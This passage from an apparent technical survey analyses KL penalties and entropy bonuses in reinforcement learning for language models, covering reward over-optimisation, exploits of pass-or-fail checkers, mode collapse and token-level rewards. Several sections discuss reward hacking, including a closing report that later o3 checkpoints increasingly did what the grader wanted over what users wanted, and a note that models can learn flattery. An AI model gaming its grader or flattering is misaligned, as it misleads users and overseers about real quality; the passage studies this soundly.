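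The proof raises the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, so these responses add at least about c to the average reward, however high t is. Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference model | Chance after the change | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
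| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, so no value of β prevents it. With a normal distribution, the penalty for the same change would grow roughly in proportion to t. The proof covers text because it requires only that each action appends a token and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If true quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, reducing β raises true quality without limit. When both are normally distributed, the gain in learned reward is split between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the error has a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of the gain is in true quality at every β.

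They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were approximately normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

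Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation, even if reward models are light-tailed, because error and quality are not independent. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores leaves average quality at 0. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

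### How much error can the objective tolerate?

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) address reward errors in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* by proving that, apart from a constant, the maximum-entropy objective equals the lowest reward the policy could receive if an adversary replaced the reward function with another from a certain set around it. The proof assumes that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action a positive probability, which a softmax does.

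A version with a reference model suits text better, and it follows from the formula for soft values. Let D = R − R_true be the amount by which the reward overrates a response. If D were the reward, no policy could get more than its soft value, β log E_ref[exp(D/β)], after paying the KL charge. Every policy therefore satisfies

E_π[R_true] ≥ E_π[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp(D/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the training objective, and the last doesn't depend on the policy. So training with a KL penalty raises a guaranteed minimum for the true reward, even if it never reaches the best policy. But if the overrating is heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and there is no guaranteed minimum, which fits Kwa and colleagues' result.

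A pass-or-fail reward can't be heavy-tailed, but it can still be exploited. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses is an exploit, which the checker scores 1 although its true value is 0, and the checker scores all other responses correctly. The table gives the last term of the bound and the proportion of the best policy's responses that are exploits, for an easy problem, which the reference model solves 30% of the time, and a hard one, which it solves once in a billion attempts.

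| β | Last term | Exploits, easy problem | Exploits, hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 3 in a million | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 3 in a million | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 3 in a million | 99.9% |

On the easy problem, honest solutions and exploits earn the same reward, so their relative odds stay the same as under the reference model, and exploits stay rare. On the hard problem there are almost no honest solutions, so the exploit comes to make up most of the output as β falls. The penalty therefore does least to prevent exploits on problems the model can't yet solve. Yuan and colleagues used a β of 0.002 for maths, which is well below the level at which the penalty would help here.

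The entropy-only version gives almost no protection for text. Its constant must be at least α log n per token even when the reward is exactly right, because the proof sums over all n possible tokens without weighting them by plausibility. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and α = 0.1, this comes to 1,151 over a 1,000-token response. A correct response with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token has an objective of 31 (1 from the reward and 30 from the entropy bonus), so the theorem guarantees only that its true reward is above about −1,120.

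Eysenbach and Levine also prove a bound for changes in the environment's transitions. When the model writes all the text, the transitions can't change, so this result matters only when the text includes search results, users' replies or other material from outside. Eysenbach and Levine ran their experiments on simulated robots.

### Does the penalty preserve variety?

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL term with preserving the reference model's diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings even a perfect solution has little diversity. For two responses to the same prompt, the best policy satisfies

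π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = (π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) · exp((R₁ − R₂)/β).

At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring text by about 10⁴³. A learned reward model will rarely give two good essays exactly the same score, so the best policy would almost always write the higher-scoring one. An entropy bonus of the same size has the same effect. If the rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions, so a correct but unusual solution remains unusual at any β.

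*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL and entropy terms prevent collapse, because the best policy gives every action a positive probability. This is true but of little practical help, since a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost certainly never be sampled.

For pass-or-fail rewards, "designed to collapse" is too strong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β goes to zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to valid responses. In that limit, the valid solutions are as varied as they were before training. The best policy is also more likely than the reference model to solve any given problem, whether in one attempt or 64.

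Real training often does worse than this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes frequent drops in multi-attempt performance even as single-attempt accuracy improves. If multi-attempt performance falls below the reference model's, training has missed the best policy for its own objective. Dymetman's explanation is that a real model can't represent the restricted distribution exactly, and that among the distributions it can represent, a smaller β favours those concentrated on fewer valid responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL term merely opposes. (The entropy collapse described in the previous section is part of the same pattern.)

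GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. They choose a high-scoring response z that the reference model finds likely, and replace the reward of every response y above a quality threshold with

R(z) + β (log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)).

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy cancels π_ref(y|x), so every response above the threshold becomes equally likely. They report greater diversity without a loss of quality in both language models and models that design molecules. The drawback for alignment is that, with the new reward, an exploit that passes the threshold is as likely as any single honest solution. In the easy problem above, exploits stayed rare only because the reference model rarely wrote them.

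### Token-level rewards from preferences

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DPO Meets PPO*, gives PPO a reward at every token. It first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with the following reward for each token:

β₁ log(π_DPO(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β₂ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

The first term is the DPO model's log-ratio, which serves as the token's reward, and the second is the usual KL penalty. A small reward model also scores the whole response, and this score is added to the last token's reward. This helps keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

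Zhong and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about search. When responses are 20 tokens long and each token has two possible values, finding the best response from whole-response scores can take 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. With exact token rewards, 16 attempts are enough if the strong model that defines the rewards gives the best response a probability of at least 1/8. In practice, DPO only estimates the token rewards.

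They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Both tests use a language model to compare the trained model's answers with a baseline's. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't need a reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.2 | 9.2 |
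| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, token rewards moved to the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, total reward equal to the small reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 and 4.1 points and matched its performance with about an eighth of the data. The last three rows help explain why. Moving the same rewards to later positions lowered the scores. In the final version, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the sum of the DPO rewards at the last token, so that only the reward model's score affected the total. This version did about as well as full RTO.

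The improvement therefore comes mainly from how the reward is distributed across the response. Spreading a fixed total over the tokens changes how quickly the model learns, but not which policy is best. If flattering responses get a higher total reward, the model will learn to flatter faster when the token rewards are better placed.

### Token-level rewards from demonstrations

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, extract token rewards from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without any preference data. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. One such method, IQ-Learn, looks for Q-values that maximise

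E_expert[Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁))] − E[V(s₀)].

Each term Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) is the reward that the Q-values imply for a token. For a softmax policy at temperature 1, Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a|s). Substituting this cancels the intermediate values and leaves the log-probability of the expert's tokens, the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

The reward in this result may not be one that the people who wrote the demonstrations cared about, which is also a limitation of the earlier theorem that every model is optimal for some reward.

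To use the idea, Li and colleagues save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning. The reward for a token is log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s), where π_SFT is the finished model and π_half is the saved copy. A reward of log π_SFT(a|s) alone would favour short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive.

They illustrate the reward with a problem about Eliza, who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. They changed a correct solution so that it multiplied her five overtime hours by 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, and most other tokens' rewards changed little. (DQO's value network also reacted to a wrong step in its examples.)

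In the main experiment, four pretrained models were fine-tuned on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained further on the same prompts using the new reward. GPT-4o compared each model's responses before and after the further training on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and the LIMA prompts. The table gives the average win rate over the three tests, where 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Reward at every token | Same total, given at the end | Every token, without the halfway copy |
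|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 | 59.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 54.8 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 | 47.9 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.1 | 62.7 | 49.2 |

Individual win rates for the full method ranged from 55.2% to 66.8%. Giving the reward at every token added 12 points for Mistral but only 1 to 3 points for the other three models, so most of their gain came from the reward itself. The halfway copy mattered far more, since without it the average win rate for every model fell below 50%.

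With this reward and a KL penalty of weight β towards the fine-tuned model, the best policy is proportional to π_SFT · (π_SFT/π_half)^(1/β), where each π is the probability of a whole response. This policy continues in the direction the model moved during the second half of fine-tuning, so it amplifies whatever the model was still learning from the demonstrations, including bad habits.

Li and colleagues also prove that improving the extracted reward improves the true one if the two are close enough. But the guaranteed gain shrinks by twice the response length times the largest error at any token. With 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, it shrinks by 20, so the guarantee is too weak for long responses.

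### Better optimisation of the same reward

Most experiments with maximum-entropy methods for language models measure performance in mathematics, and few measure honesty or harmlessness. The chat tests above are closer to everyday use, but they rely on another language model to choose the better answer. ShiQ's tests used conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model scored the answers. A higher score on such tests may mean that the trained model has become more helpful or honest, or only that it has learned to produce answers that the scoring model rates highly.

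*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested for the second possibility. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader wanted.

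A better optimiser doesn't address this problem. Suppose the grader scores one response 0.1 higher than the response users want. By the odds formula, the best policy shifts the odds towards the higher-scoring response by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by about 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. Replay, soft critics and token-level credit could all help a model reach that policy with fewer responses, but they wouldn't change which response it favours. A strong KL penalty would limit the shift, but it would also limit what the model learns from correct rewards.

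The o3 results compare stages of a single run, so they can't show how much a KL penalty or entropy bonus would help. To test this directly, one could train the same model with and without each term, then measure how often each version sides with its grader.
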